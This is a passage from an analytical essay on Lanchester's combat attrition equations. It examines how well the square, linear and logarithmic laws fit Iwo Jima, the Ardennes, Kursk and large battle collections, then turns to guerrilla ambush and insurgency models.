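Engel chose B so that the Japanese would run out of men at the right time, and A so that the Americans would lose about the right number. The calculated curve therefore had to start at the right value and end close to the right one, so only its shape in between could have been wrong.

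The equations have modest success in matching the shape of the American loss curve. The Americans lost 13,660 men in the first 14 days, and the equations give 13,368. Spreading the losses evenly over 28 days would give only about 10,100 by day 14. American losses fell as the Japanese became fewer, roughly as the square law predicts, but any law in which a smaller enemy does less damage also predicts some decline.

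The Japanese half of the model is almost untested, since Engel calculated the Japanese troop numbers from the equations he was trying to verify. Robert Helmbold's figures allow a partial check. They put the number of Japanese still fighting on day 28 at 2,000, while Engel's values imply about 4,400. Hartley (1990), in *Confirming the Lanchestrian Linear-Logarithmic Model of Attrition*, re-estimated both parameters to match Helmbold's figures and got A = 0.0623 and B = 0.0116. The correction matters little for comparing the two sides, since the defender is still about five times as effective, but it shows how far the Japanese curve can move without spoiling the fit of the American curve.

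Hartley also objected to judging the fit by the number of men in action. That number changes slowly, by 1 or 2 per cent on most days, so a model can get it nearly right while getting the losses badly wrong. The Americans lost 1,118 men on day 13 and 204 on day 14, but Engel's equations give 760 and 725. Attrition laws are meant to predict losses, so Hartley compared the daily casualties instead. He used a version of R² (a measure of fit in which 1 is perfect) adapted to both sides, and found a value of only 0.48 for the square law.

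He then fitted a law intermediate between the linear and the logarithmic to the same casualties, with an exponent α of about 0.65. It scored 0.41. On another measure, where lower is better, the square law scored 0.14 and the intermediate law 0.15. Hartley called the two fits comparable and neither exceptionally good. Yet the laws differ greatly in the weight they give to numbers. To break even, a side outnumbered two to one needs four times its opponent's effectiveness under the square law, but only about 1.6 times under the intermediate law.

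### Five fits to the same battle

Stymfal used modern computing power to make a wider comparison. For each law, he tried many values for the two parameters, simulated the battle day by day with the known landings, and kept the pair that best matched the recorded American strengths. He also let the exponents p and q in Bracken's general equations vary freely between 0 and 1.5, which took over three billion simulated battles.

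| Law | α | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Bracken's equations, best exponents (p = 1.05, q = 0) | 2.05 | 0.9946 |
| Square law, best values | 2 | 0.9944 |
| Square law, Engel's values | 2 | 0.9937 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 0.9414 |
| Linear law (area fire) | 1 | 0.9027 |

The best fit is almost exactly the square law, and freeing the exponents improves R² by only 0.0002. The square law's R² is 0.053 higher than the logarithmic law's and 0.092 higher than the linear law's. Engel, fitting by hand, came within 0.001 of the best possible score. These results are weaker support for him than they appear, because Stymfal also found a wide range of other exponents that scored above 0.99. He concluded that a law need not be close to the square law to fit very well.

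All the scores are high partly because of how he calculated them. His R² is the squared correlation between the recorded and calculated strengths, which measures whether two curves rise and fall together and ignores any constant gap between them. Every model also includes the two landings as known inputs, and these cause the largest rises in the curve. A rule that the Americans lost 580 men every day, however many were left on either side, overestimates American strength by almost 6,000 men, or 10 per cent, by day 13, but its R² is still about 0.91. That is slightly better than the linear law's score, so an R² of 0.9 on these data is weak evidence that a model is right.

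The logarithmic law's score is even less meaningful. Under that law, American losses do not depend on how many Japanese are left, so nobody can tell from the American record how fast the Japanese died. In Stymfal's fit, the Japanese lose 52 per cent of their men every day and have fewer than 200 after a week, yet the Americans keep losing 1 per cent of their force per day for another four weeks.

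The linear law did badly for a more specific reason. Its equations never bring a force to zero, so Stymfal required that no more than 200 Japanese remain at the end, a limit he admits was mostly arbitrary. Meeting that limit requires heavy Japanese losses from the start, and because the two sides' losses are tied together, it requires heavy early American losses too. The fitted curve has the Americans losing about 2,700 men on the first day, but they actually lost 1,161. The best fit leaves almost exactly 200 Japanese, so the limit worsened the fit, and a looser one would have raised the linear law's score. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

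Stymfal thinks a daily record of Japanese losses would probably change the scores drastically. Currently, each model's estimates of Japanese troop numbers can be checked only for the first and last days.

He also checked whether effectiveness stayed constant, as Lanchester's equations require. He worked out A for each day from Engel's calculated Japanese strengths and found that it varied widely. It tended to fall over the full 36 days but showed no clear trend up to day 28, so Engel may have been right to treat the last week separately.

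### How well Iwo Jima suits the model

A good defence of Engel is that few battles come so close to the conditions in Lanchester's equations, and if the square law failed here, it would be hard to expect it to work elsewhere. The Japanese were on an isolated island and could neither withdraw nor receive help. The Americans attacked and the Japanese defended throughout, without major counterattacks or flanking movements. Both forces were large, and they fought continuously until the Japanese had almost nobody left. Osipov's difficulty, that armies usually stop fighting after losing a modest share of their men, therefore hardly arises.

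The battle met the square law's other conditions less well. The law assumes that everyone can find a target, but Alexander, in *Closing In*, describes a "rarely visible enemy" two weeks into the battle. If the Americans were often shelling caves without seeing who was inside, the battle mixed area fire with aimed fire and followed neither the linear nor the square law exactly. Stymfal recommends trying different exponents for the two sides, but he warns that without Japanese data almost any such model could be made to fit.

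Space was also short. For the first four days, part of the American force fought for Mount Suribachi, at the southern end of the island. Stymfal argues that this did not weaken the attack in the north, because there was no room at the front for more men. But if extra men could not have fought, American strength did not grow with the square of the number ashore, at least in those days. The square law could still fit American losses well, because under it those losses depend on how many Japanese are shooting. American numbers would instead affect Japanese losses, which nobody recorded.

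Iwo Jima therefore supports one half of the square law much better than the other. Engel wrote that such studies become more valuable when repeated often enough to allow general conclusions. His study is hard to repeat because the battles that suit the equations tend to have the worst records. MacKay points out that it is hard to keep accurate daily figures during "constant tactically-blind slaughter", and that where good figures exist, they more often describe a series of separate small engagements.

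## The Ardennes, Kursk and large collections of battles

Engel could not check the Japanese half of his model of Iwo Jima because nobody kept a daily record of Japanese strength. However, two databases, completed in 1989 and 1996, give both sides' daily strength and losses for the whole Ardennes campaign and for two weeks of the Battle of Kursk. Analysts have fitted Lanchester's equations to these data many times, and their estimates of the exponent α range from below zero to above three.

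### What the two databases count

The Ardennes data cover 15 December 1944 to 16 January 1945, when German armies broke through the American lines in Belgium and Luxembourg and the Allies drove them back. The Kursk data cover 4 to 18 July 1943 on the southern side of a Soviet-held bulge in the front, which the Germans were trying to cut off. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) lists the daily Kursk figures, which the Dupuy Institute and the US Army's Center for Army Analysis compiled from German and Russian archives.

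The Kursk figures used in these tests give each side's numbers of soldiers, tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery pieces, and its losses in each category. They exclude supply and support troops. Casualties include the sick and injured as well as the killed, wounded and missing, and a damaged tank counts as lost even if a workshop later repairs it. German tank numbers rose from 426 to 588 in the last three days, although the Germans were still losing tanks.

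On every day but one, more than half of the Soviet soldiers at Kursk were in formations that were not fighting. Dinges therefore made three versions of the data, covering all combat formations, those in contact with the enemy, and those that were fighting. The choice can reverse the force ratio. On 5 July, the first day of heavy fighting, the Soviets outnumbered the Germans by 1.7 to 1 overall, but the Germans outnumbered the Soviets by 2.9 to 1 in the formations that were fighting.

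### Fits to the Ardennes

The first fit to the Ardennes data was by Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*. He needed a single number for each side's strength, so he counted a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40, and added them up. He used only ten of the 33 days, 16 to 25 December, because the intensity of the fighting varied so much. He then tried many combinations of effectiveness, p and q, and kept the one that came closest to the recorded daily losses. (As before, α = 1 + p − q, where p applies to the enemy's numbers and q to a side's own.)

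Bracken also allowed for which side was attacking, with a factor that multiplies the defender's losses and divides the attacker's. The best-fitting value was 1.25, so attackers had an advantage. With this factor he found p = 1 and q = 1, so α = 1, which is the linear law. Without it he found p = 1.3 and q = 0.7, so α = 1.6. When he added support troops, α was 0.6 with the factor and 1.4 without. Bracken thought all four results supported the linear law, but their practical implications differ. A side outnumbered two to one needs 1.5 times the enemy's effectiveness to break even if α is 0.6, and three times if it is 1.6.

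*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and treated all reinforcements as present from the start. It found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted, and that the results were closest to the logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's. Hartley, also using nearly the whole campaign, preferred a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws. *Applying Lanchester's linear law to model the Ardennes campaign* (Chen and Chu, 2001) returned to the linear law but added a variable for when the two sides switched between attack and defence. Later analysts used the square law in a similar way and reported an even better fit. Analysts have therefore matched each of the standard laws to the same campaign.

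### Fits to Kursk

Dinges applied two methods to each version of the Kursk data. One was Bracken's search, with the same weights for weapons. The other was a regression that Turker Turkes, following Fricker, had used on Kursk a year earlier. It takes logarithms of both sides of the equation, which makes p and q the slopes of a straight-line relationship, so standard statistical methods can estimate them.

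In the table below, an R² of 0 means that the fit is no better than assuming the average loss every day.

| Formations counted | Method | p | q | α | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Search | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.9 | 0.09 |
| All | Regression | 5.75 | 3.34 | 3.4 | 0.11 |
| In contact | Search | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | −0.01 |
| In contact | Regression | −0.83 | 1.16 | −1.0 | −0.02 |
| Fighting | Search | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
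| Fighting | Regression | 0.57 | 1.69 | −0.1 | 0.55 |

A negative α would mean that extra soldiers make an army weaker. The fits are best for the formations that were fighting, but even there one method gives roughly the square law and the other roughly the logarithmic law.

Dinges also fixed p and q at the values for each standard law and looked for the best weights for soldiers and weapons. For the fighting formations, the linear law had an R² of 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29. He concluded that the linear law describes Kursk best. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used both databases and found that many versions of the equations fit about equally well, but none fits very well. They also found that an analyst can get about the same result from any of the three laws by choosing suitable values for effectiveness.

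Das (2026), in *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations*, tried to improve on this by separating tanks from artillery. In his equation for the whole battle, a side's tank losses rise with the 0.40 power of the number of enemy tanks and the 0.13 power of its own, which would give α of about 1.3 for tanks alone. The exponents for artillery are both about 0.14. All four exponents are small, so large changes in numbers have little effect on losses.

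Das reports an R² of 1 when he fits the model to each day separately. But this uses eight adjustable values per day to match two numbers, the tank losses on each side, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. The results also look arbitrary. The model attributes 104 of the 105 Soviet tanks lost on the first day of heavy fighting to artillery, and 116 of the 117 lost the next day to German tanks.

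### Why the answers disagree

The main problem is that the size of the armies changed very little while their losses changed a lot. With Bracken's weights, total German strength at Kursk stayed within a range of about 4 per cent after the first day. Under the square law, Soviet losses should have been nearly as steady, but they varied by a factor of 14, from about 2,100 to 28,500 on the same weighted scale, which is too much for the changes in German strength to explain.

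Many different exponents fit about equally well because, when numbers hardly change, using a different exponent hardly changes the predictions once effectiveness is adjusted to match. In the table, the fits for all formations with α of −0.9 and 3.4 differ by only 0.02 in R². Turkes plotted the error for a wide range of p and q and found the surface very flat around its lowest point, so small changes in the handling of the data could move the best-fitting values a long way.

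The numbers in fighting formations vary much more, which helps to explain why Dinges got better fits from them. However, they partly reflect how much fighting took place each day. About 253,000 Soviet soldiers were in fighting formations on 12 July, when the Soviets counterattacked near Prokhorovka, and they had 18,072 casualties. On 17 July, there were 38,000, with 457 casualties. Losses would therefore rise with a side's own numbers even if those numbers had no effect on how dangerous the fighting was.

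The choice of days matters for a similar reason. About 28,500 of the weighted Soviet losses fell on 12 July, far more than on any other day, so a fit that minimises squared errors depends heavily on how well it matches that day. It also matters who was attacking. In later work, Thomas Lucas and Dinges divided Kursk into four phases, from the German attack on prepared defences to the German withdrawal. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that this raised the R² of all three laws to about 0.8. But predicting the average loss for each phase also gave 0.8, so the size of the armies added almost nothing to the fit once the phase was known.

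The weights given to weapons make only a modest difference to the fit. Even with a tank counted as 20 men, soldiers made up about 90 per cent of total Soviet strength on 12 July, though tanks accounted for 29 per cent of the losses. Dinges got his best fit by giving a tank the same weight as a soldier, which is almost the same as ignoring tanks. Using Bracken's weights instead lowered the R² only from 0.62 to 0.55.

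The regression method can miss the exponents that give the highest R², because it works with logarithms and so minimises percentage errors, while R² measures errors in the number of losses. Dinges's linear law had an R² of 0.62, but his best regression with p and q left free had only 0.57. If that regression had found the best exponents, its R² would have been at least 0.62, because the linear law (p = q = 1) was one of the options.

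Pincombe and colleagues instead compared the ratio of Soviet to German losses on each day with the ratio of their numbers. As the Soviets become relatively more numerous, the loss ratio should fall under the square law, stay constant under the linear law and rise under the logarithmic law. The loss ratio rose with the ratio of numbers, with a correlation of 0.70. They call this unequivocal support for the logarithmic law, which seems too strong for 14 days of data from one battle. The loss ratio was again highest on 12 July, when the Soviets were attacking and had about seven casualties for each German one.

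Their finding about ammunition is a bigger problem for all of Lanchester's equations. Soviet losses closely followed the product of the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used and the number of Soviet soldiers, with a correlation of 0.89, as one would expect from area fire. But from the fourth day on, the amount of ammunition the Germans used was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. Lanchester's equations assume that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots, which apparently wasn't true at Kursk.

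### The least-action model

Liang and colleagues (December 2025) claim a much better fit to Kursk. They start from the square law and add the principle of least action from physics, under which a system follows the path that makes a quantity called the action as small as possible, or at least stationary. In their test, the model forecasts each side's strength one day ahead. Its average error for the Germans is about 0.14 per cent, with an R² of 0.98, whereas the square law's R² is negative. For the Soviets, the model's R² is only 0.24 to 0.37.

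The model's mathematics uses a starting strength and a final strength. The final strength comes from the principle of least action, not from the historical record, but the model starts again from the recorded strength every day. Since the Germans lost less than 1 per cent of their men on an average day, even a forecast of no losses would give nearly the right strength for the next day.

The high R² for the Germans comes mostly from reinforcements, which the forecasts take as known. About 15,600 men joined the German force on 8 July, and this one arrival accounts for most of the day-to-day variation in German strength. A much simpler rule does equally well. It predicts that each day's losses will equal the previous day's and adds the recorded arrivals. Applied to Dinges's figures for all German formations, it also gives an R² of 0.98 and an average error of 0.14 per cent. Without the arrivals,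 its R² falls to about 0.55.

The model also doesn't measure the weight of numbers, because its final formula leaves out the size of the enemy. In that formula, a side's strength tomorrow is its strength today times a fraction estimated from its own recent losses. This makes the model a version of the logarithmic law in which the rate of loss can change daily.

### Losses that follow a side's own size

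Lanchester did not propose the logarithmic law. It came out of attempts to fit his equations to records of real battles. In its simplest form,

dR/dt = −gR

dG/dt = −rG

Here g is the fraction of the red force lost per unit of time, and r is the fraction of the green force lost. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives r ln R − g ln G = constant. If g and r are both 10 per cent, an army of 1,000 loses 100 men while an army of 500 loses 50, so the larger army remains twice as large.

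It seems odd that the number of enemies shooting should make no difference to a side's losses. One possible reason is that some losses, such as disease and desertion, do not come from enemy fire. In a 1966 study of the American Civil War, Herbert Weiss suggested another reason, which is that as an army grows it becomes a bigger target, but a smaller share of its men can fire effectively. He found that in small battles the side with more men tended to lose fewer, as the square law predicts, but in battles with more than about 15,000 men on each side, a side's losses tended to rise with its own numbers.

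Osipov's exponent of 1.5, from his 38 battles, was a step in the same direction. As Pincombe and colleagues explain, he noticed that in large battles a side's casualties seemed to grow in proportion to the enemy's numbers and to the square root of its own. This gives p = 1 and q = 0.5, so α = 1.5.

### Tests across many battles

Most old battles have no daily record, only the size of each army at the start and its total casualties. Daniel Willard worked out how to test the laws with these in 1962, using land battles from 1618 to 1905. Johnson (1989), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, reviews this work and later studies of the same kind. If red and green start with R₀ and G₀ men, Willard's equation is

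log (red casualties / green casualties) = constant + γ log (G₀/R₀)

The exponent γ equals p − q, or α − 1, so it should be 1 under the square law, 0 under the linear law and −1 under the logarithmic law. Willard expected a value between 0 and 1, since a large battle is a mixture of small fights, some following the square law and some the linear law. He got values between −0.27 and −0.87, mostly around −0.5. If the constant favours neither side, an army twice as large as its enemy has about 1.4 times as many casualties as the enemy at γ = −0.5, compared with half as many under the square law.

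Robert Helmbold, one of Osipov's translators, found −0.37 for 92 battles. Janice Fain's 1977 paper, which the Dupuy Institute reprinted, covers 60 short engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944. She hoped that two or three days of continuous fighting would fit Lanchester's equations better than a long battle. She found −0.59, almost the same as Willard's figure, but force ratios explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in casualty ratios. Hartley and Helmbold estimated p at about 0.45 and q at about 0.75.

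Johnson's own test used 157 mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center. Soldiers and vehicles there fire lasers at each other, and sensors record every hit, so the data are unusually good and most of the shooting is aimed fire. Aimed fire should have favoured the square law, but γ was −0.91, very close to the logarithmic law's value, with an R² of 0.48. Johnson thought the main reason was suppression, meaning that soldiers under fire take cover and stop shooting, and that poor control of fire also contributed.

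| Study | Battles | α |
|---|---|---|
| Osipov | 38, nineteenth and early twentieth centuries | 1.5 |
| Willard | Land battles, 1618–1905 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Helmbold | 92 historical battles | 0.6 |
| Hartley and Helmbold | Historical battles | 0.7 |
| Fain | 60 engagements in Italy, 1943–1944 | 0.4 |
| Johnson | 157 training battles | 0.1 |

Rubio-Campillo (2016), in *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, compared four models on more than a thousand battles between 1620 and 1905, split into four periods. The simulation of each battle started with the recorded armies and a randomly drawn relative effectiveness for the two sides, and ran until one side had lost as many men as it really did. Rubio-Campillo ran each model a million times for each period and kept the runs whose casualties were closest to the recorded ones.

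The square law was not among the selected models in any period, although it should have become more accurate as weapons gained range. The best model was a new version of the logarithmic law in which both armies become less effective as they tire. The ordinary logarithmic law came next.

The advantage of the tiredness model may not mean much. Tiredness divides both sides' losses by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged, so the models with and without tiredness predict the same casualties on one side for given casualties on the other. Tiredness should change only the length of the battle, which the comparison did not use. The better score could be because the simulated losses per step shrink as the armies tire, so the program overshoots the recorded casualties by less when it stops. The stronger result is that both versions of the logarithmic law beat Lanchester's original laws.

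### Have the laws failed?

In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed*, Christopher Lawrence, who managed the creation of both daily databases, lists nine tests since 1975. None of them established the square law or, in his view, the linear law. He concludes that no test on real combat data has ever shown that Lanchester's equations apply to ground combat.

Lawrence calls the nine tests separate and independent, but seven of them used the same two campaigns. He also says that Lanchester did not think the equations should apply on land, which is hard to reconcile with Lanchester's examples of riflemen and machine gunners. Even so, many analysts have looked for the square law in land battles, and almost none have found it.

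One reply is that these records cannot test a model of a single continuous fight. Suppose a battle consists of many separate fights between 100 men on each side, all of which follow the square law. On a day with twice as many of these fights, both armies have twice as many men in action and twice as many casualties. The extra men are in other fights and do not help to concentrate fire, so the totals make it look as if losses simply rise with a side's own numbers. Fain mentions a study of Korean War battles that made simulated units follow the tactics of the real ones and came within 1 to 13 per cent of the actual casualties. The method forced the model to match the beginning and end of each battle, so this result is weaker support than it seems.

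This defence is reasonable, but if the square law holds only inside small fights, many military simulations are wrong to apply it to the total size of two armies. Fain's short engagements should also have shown some improvement, but they did not.

A second problem is that armies choose when to fight. L. R. Speight suggested that commanders work out how many men they need for a task, so that the numbers in the records already reflect how hard the fight was likely to be. The effect on a collection of battles can be large. Suppose that the square law is true, but that armies only fight when they are evenly matched, so that rR² = gG². Red loses gG men for every rR that green loses. Since g = rR²/G², that ratio is

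gG/rR = R/G

A small army that accepts battle usually has something in its favour, such as better troops or a strong position. If that advantage exactly offsets its smaller numbers, both the square law and the linear law predict that an army twice as large as its enemy will have twice as many casualties. The logarithmic law predicts the same ratio for equal soldiers. A method that ignores the smaller army's advantage will therefore underestimate the value of numbers.

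Pincombe and colleagues doubt that planning explains the pattern at Kursk. They argue that planning could produce false support for the logarithmic law only if the linear and square laws were both operating, and they found no sign of either. Their argument is less convincing for collections of battles, where the relative effectiveness of the two sides changes from one battle to the next.

Fain's study offers some evidence that choice matters. When she replaced the number of men with a measure of combat power that also allowed for weapons, terrain, weather, defensive positions and, where possible, morale and leadership, γ rose from −0.59 to 0.47, which corresponds to α of about 1.5. But the measure depends on analysts' judgements after the event, and it explained only about 9 per cent of the variation. The low exponents in these studies are therefore good evidence that larger armies did not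 usually suffer fewer casualties, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if one added men to an army and changed nothing else.

### The three-to-one rule and who wins

The 3:1 rule says that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Critics object that it is unclear what to count and that there is little evidence for the rule. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (Liang and Zhong, 2025) examines the rule using the square law with random variation added.

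Without the random part, three to one is enough under the square law as long as each defender is less than nine times as effective as each attacker. The limit falls if the attackers are less willing to take losses. If they give up after losing 30 per cent of their men and the defenders hold out until they have lost 50 per cent, it is 6.12:

9 × (1 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.5²) = 6.12

No single force ratio can be right for every attack, and how much a three-to-one advantage in numbers can offset depends heavily on the exponent. If α is 0.7, as Hartley and Helmbold estimated, it offsets only about a twofold advantage in effectiveness, instead of the ninefold advantage it would offset under the square law.

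Liang and Zhong add chance by treating the sizes of the two armies like the positions of particles moved by random collisions. They add up the probabilities of all the paths the battle could take. When the defenders are exactly nine times as effective, the attackers' chance of winning is about even. On either side of that value, the better-placed side's chance of winning starts higher and falls towards 50 per cent over time. When the defenders are willing to take heavier losses, they can remain the favourites somewhat below the limit of 6.12.

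These probabilities are doubtful because the model seems to exaggerate the role of chance. To derive the size of the random variation, Liang and Zhong give each soldier the whole army's risk of a casualty and then add up the variation over all the soldiers. As a result, a battle of 6,000 against 2,000 is just as unpredictable in the model as one of 60 against 20. If hits are separate random events, luck should mostly average out in the larger battle. Liang and Zhong also do not test the model on any real battles.

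Historical records give little support to any fixed ratio. Attackers won 34 of Fain's 60 engagements and defenders won 23, with three unclear. Most of the force ratios were between 1.5 and 4, and neither her data nor Willard's showed that the ratio was a good predictor of success. Willard concluded that force ratios have little to do with who wins, and Helmbold concluded that victory depends mainly on other things. Part of the reason is probably, again, how commanders choose their battles. If they attack weak positions with a small advantage and strong ones with a large advantage, numbers can matter a great deal in every battle and still predict the winner poorly.

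## Guerrilla ambushes and insurgency

Seymour Deitchman combined the square law and the linear law in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) to model a fight between hidden guerrillas, who use aimed fire, and exposed regular soldiers, who can only use area fire. Neither law fits such a fight on its own. He wanted to explain why armies seemed to need so many soldiers to defeat guerrillas.

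Deitchman estimated the force ratios in guerrilla wars between 1945 and 1962. Taylor (1980), in *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*, concludes from these estimates that regular soldiers had to outnumber guerrillas by more than ten to one to win. The figures describe whole wars, in which an army has to guard every place that guerrillas might attack, so most of its soldiers are absent from any one fight. They also show only a correlation, and a government that can field ten soldiers for every guerrilla probably has other advantages.

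Deitchman first tried some equations by Herbert Weiss for armies that fight in small groups. Each group fights to the finish under the square law, and the survivors then take on a fresh enemy group. A group's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its size, and the number of groups is the army's total divided by the size of a group. The strength of the whole army is therefore

effectiveness × total numbers × size of each group.

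This is the square law if the whole army fights as one group, and the linear law if everyone fights alone. If an army outnumbers the guerrillas four to one and its soldiers are twice as effective, the guerrillas need bands eight times as large as the army's patrols to break even. In real wars, guerrillas often won local fights with equal or smaller numbers, so Deitchman looked for a tactic that could make up the difference and settled on the ambush.

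### Deitchman's equations

Suppose a column of R regulars walks into an ambush by G guerrillas. The guerrillas can see the regulars and pick them off one by one. The regulars can only shoot into the general area where the guerrillas are hiding, so their success depends on how many guerrillas are there:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rRG

Here g is the number of regulars that one guerrilla hits per minute, and r is the fraction of the guerrillas that one regular hits per minute. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

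dR/dG = g/rR

So rR dR = g dG, and integrating gives

½rR² − gG = constant.

The regulars' fighting strength is ½rR² and the guerrillas' is gG. The regulars' strength grows with the square of their numbers because a larger column does more damage without losing men any faster. A larger band of guerrillas also does more damage, but it gives the regulars more targets to hit, so its strength grows only in proportion to its numbers.

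This seems to favour the regulars, but they may still need a large force because r is so small. If g = 0.05 and r = 0.0005, each guerrilla hits a regular every 20 minutes, while each regular, firing at a band of 20, hits a guerrilla every 100 minutes. The sides are evenly matched when R² = 2gG/r, which is 200G for these values.

| Guerrillas | Regulars needed to break even | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
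| 5 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 63 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 126 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 316 | 0.6 |

Taylor estimates the rates from the size of the targets. A guerrilla's shot has a one in ten chance of killing an exposed regular. Two guerrillas can easily hide in 1,600 square feet, and each presents a target of about one square foot, so a random shot into that area has a one in 1,600 chance of hitting a particular guerrilla. If everyone fires equally fast, 2g/r is 2 × 0.1 × 1,600 = 320, and two guerrillas can match √640, or about 25, regulars. These figures are plausible guesses, and two men are too few for equations that deal in averages. But they show how guerrillas in an ambush could match more than ten times their number without better weapons.

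### The advantage of small ambushes

The break-even ratio falls as the band grows because a larger band is easier to hit. With 80 guerrillas in the area instead of 20, each of the regulars' shots is four times as likely to hit somebody. Four times as many guerrillas can therefore match only twice as many regulars.

Guerrillas lose no fighting strength in this model by splitting up, because their strength grows only in proportion to their numbers. A single column of 126 regulars is an even match for 80 guerrillas, whether it meets them all together or in four bands of 20, one after another. But if the bands threaten four different places and the army has to protect them all at once, it needs about 63 regulars in each, or 253 altogether. Splitting up therefore helps the guerrillas when it forces the army to divide too, since dividing weakens only the army.

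Guerrillas also benefit from ambushing small columns. In this example, guerrillas who defeat a column of R men lose R²/200 of their own. They lose about three men destroying a column of 25, and 50 men destroying a column of 100. A larger band loses the same number of men, but a smaller share of its total.

These results assume that a larger band hides in the same amount of space as a smaller one. If 80 guerrillas spread out over four times the area that 20 would occupy, they are no easier to hit, and the army needs about 253 regulars to match them. The break-even ratio stays at 3.2 regulars per guerrilla for a band of any size, as long as its area grows in proportion. A large band that can find enough cover therefore has less reason to split up than the table suggests.

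Deitchman concluded that, other things being equal, the side that walks into an ambush cannot win, and that armies should set ambushes of their own. With the rates used here, his claim that the ambushed side cannot win holds for equal forces of fewer than 200. In larger fights, the guerrillas would be packed so densely that even blind fire would hit them often enough for the ambushed side to win. He thought the overall force ratios would be "extremely difficult to reduce".

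### Skirmishes, ambushes and sieges

In Deitchman's model, the regulars never find out where the guerrillas are, so they fire blindly throughout. At the rates above, 20 guerrillas who ambush a column of 40 regulars destroy it in about 56 minutes. Real soldiers take cover and start to look for their attackers. The regulars outnumber the guerrillas for the first 35 minutes, so if they learn to aim as well as the guerrillas within that time, they have the advantage under the square law.

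Schaffer (1967), in *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*, a RAND Corporation study for the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency, let the equations change as the fight goes on. The regulars are easy targets at first but become harder to hit as they take cover, and their own fire shifts from area fire to aimed fire. Each regular's rate of success is

b₁(1 − e^(−γt)) + b₂G e^(−γt)

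where b₁ is his effectiveness with aimed fire, b₂ is the fraction of the guerrillas he hits with area fire, and γ is how quickly he recovers from the surprise. At the start this is Deitchman's model, and later it becomes the square law.

An ambush gives a much smaller advantage in Schaffer's model. When neither side had supporting weapons, ambushers usually beat forces 50 per cent larger than their own, and often forces twice as large, compared with 12 to 1 in Taylor's example. Taylor points out that even this smaller advantage depends on the regulars being slow to aim or less than perfectly disciplined. Most of the advantage in Deitchman's model therefore comes from assuming that the regulars keep firing blindly. Schaffer's guerrillas, unlike Deitchman's, also have a reason to leave early. Their ambush can succeed even if the regulars recover, as long as they get away before the larger force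 can use its numbers.

Schaffer found that ambushes generally succeeded even against troops with fast-acting supporting weapons. He thought the weapons under study were geared too much toward causing casualties and too little toward stopping the ambushers from shooting. He suggested replacing fragmentation grenades with tear gas.

Schaffer also modeled skirmishes, where surprise matters little. Riflemen on both sides use aimed fire, and men can surrender or desert. He assumed that each casualty might cause up to one other man to surrender, and that a side outnumbered two to one might lose an additional man per minute to desertion. A typical rifleman in the model fires five rounds a minute and puts an enemy out of action every 25 minutes. In 36 combinations of these factors, a side with 1.5 times the enemy's numbers always won.

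The square law explains this result. At odds of 1.5 to 1, the smaller side needs 1.5², or 2.25, times the effectiveness of the larger side to break even. Desertion in these cases could at most double the losses the smaller side caused, which is less than the 2.25 required. At odds of 1.3 to 1, the smaller side needs only 1.69 times the effectiveness, so poor morale on the larger side can decide the fight.

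A siege begins with a barrage, which weakens the defences but gives away the surprise, and then the attackers assault. During the assault, the defenders can see the attackers, but the attackers have to search for defenders behind cover, and take longer to find one when fewer are left. Taylor's version of the equations has the same form as Deitchman's, with the defenders as the hidden side. Guerrillas who storm a fort therefore lose the advantage they had in an ambush.

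Schaffer chose his numbers for illustration and did not fit the models to recorded fights. He also warned that the models could not predict how an insurgency would end, because they leave out politics, terror and most recruitment. He thought they might be more useful for judging whether either side's casualty claims were believable.

### Hiding among civilians

A better-armed army has a reason to keep its distance from guerrillas, because under the linear law better weapons make up for smaller numbers more easily. Bellany (2002), in *Fighting Asymmetric Wars*, argued that an army wanting to save its soldiers' lives will therefore prefer artillery and air strikes to close combat. Bellany thought American and British commanders in Afghanistan had understood this, whereas the British in the Boer War (1899–1902) had let a mobile enemy concentrate against them at close range.

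The drawback of firing from a distance is that an army has less control over whom it hits, so it needs better intelligence and is more likely to hit civilians and its own side. Bellany wrote in October 2002, when the better-armed side seemed to be winning in Afghanistan, and did not test the argument on casualty data.

To include intelligence in Deitchman's model, let μ be the share of the army's fire that good information directs at insurgents. The rest falls at random on a population of P people, of whom G are insurgents. If r is now the number of people that one soldier hits per unit of time, the insurgents' losses are

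dG/dt = −rR[μ + (1 − μ)G/P]

This equation describes aimed fire when μ = 1 and area fire when μ = 0. Moshe Kress and Niall MacKay studied a similar equation in "Bits or Shots in Combat?" (2014), but measured random fire against the guerrillas' starting numbers instead of the whole population. In their version, complete ignorance only halves the army's strength, as does being unable to recognise its kills. Extra firepower therefore usually helps more than the same percentage increase in information, though the better purchase depends on what each costs.

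Information matters much more when there are many civilians. Suppose that 100 insurgents live among 9,900 civilians, and that a soldier is as effective as an insurgent whenever he knows whom to shoot. Solving the equations for a fight to the finish gives the following results:

| Share of fire directed by good information | Soldiers needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,414 |
| 0.1 | 307 |
| 0.5 | 141 |
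| 1 | 100 |

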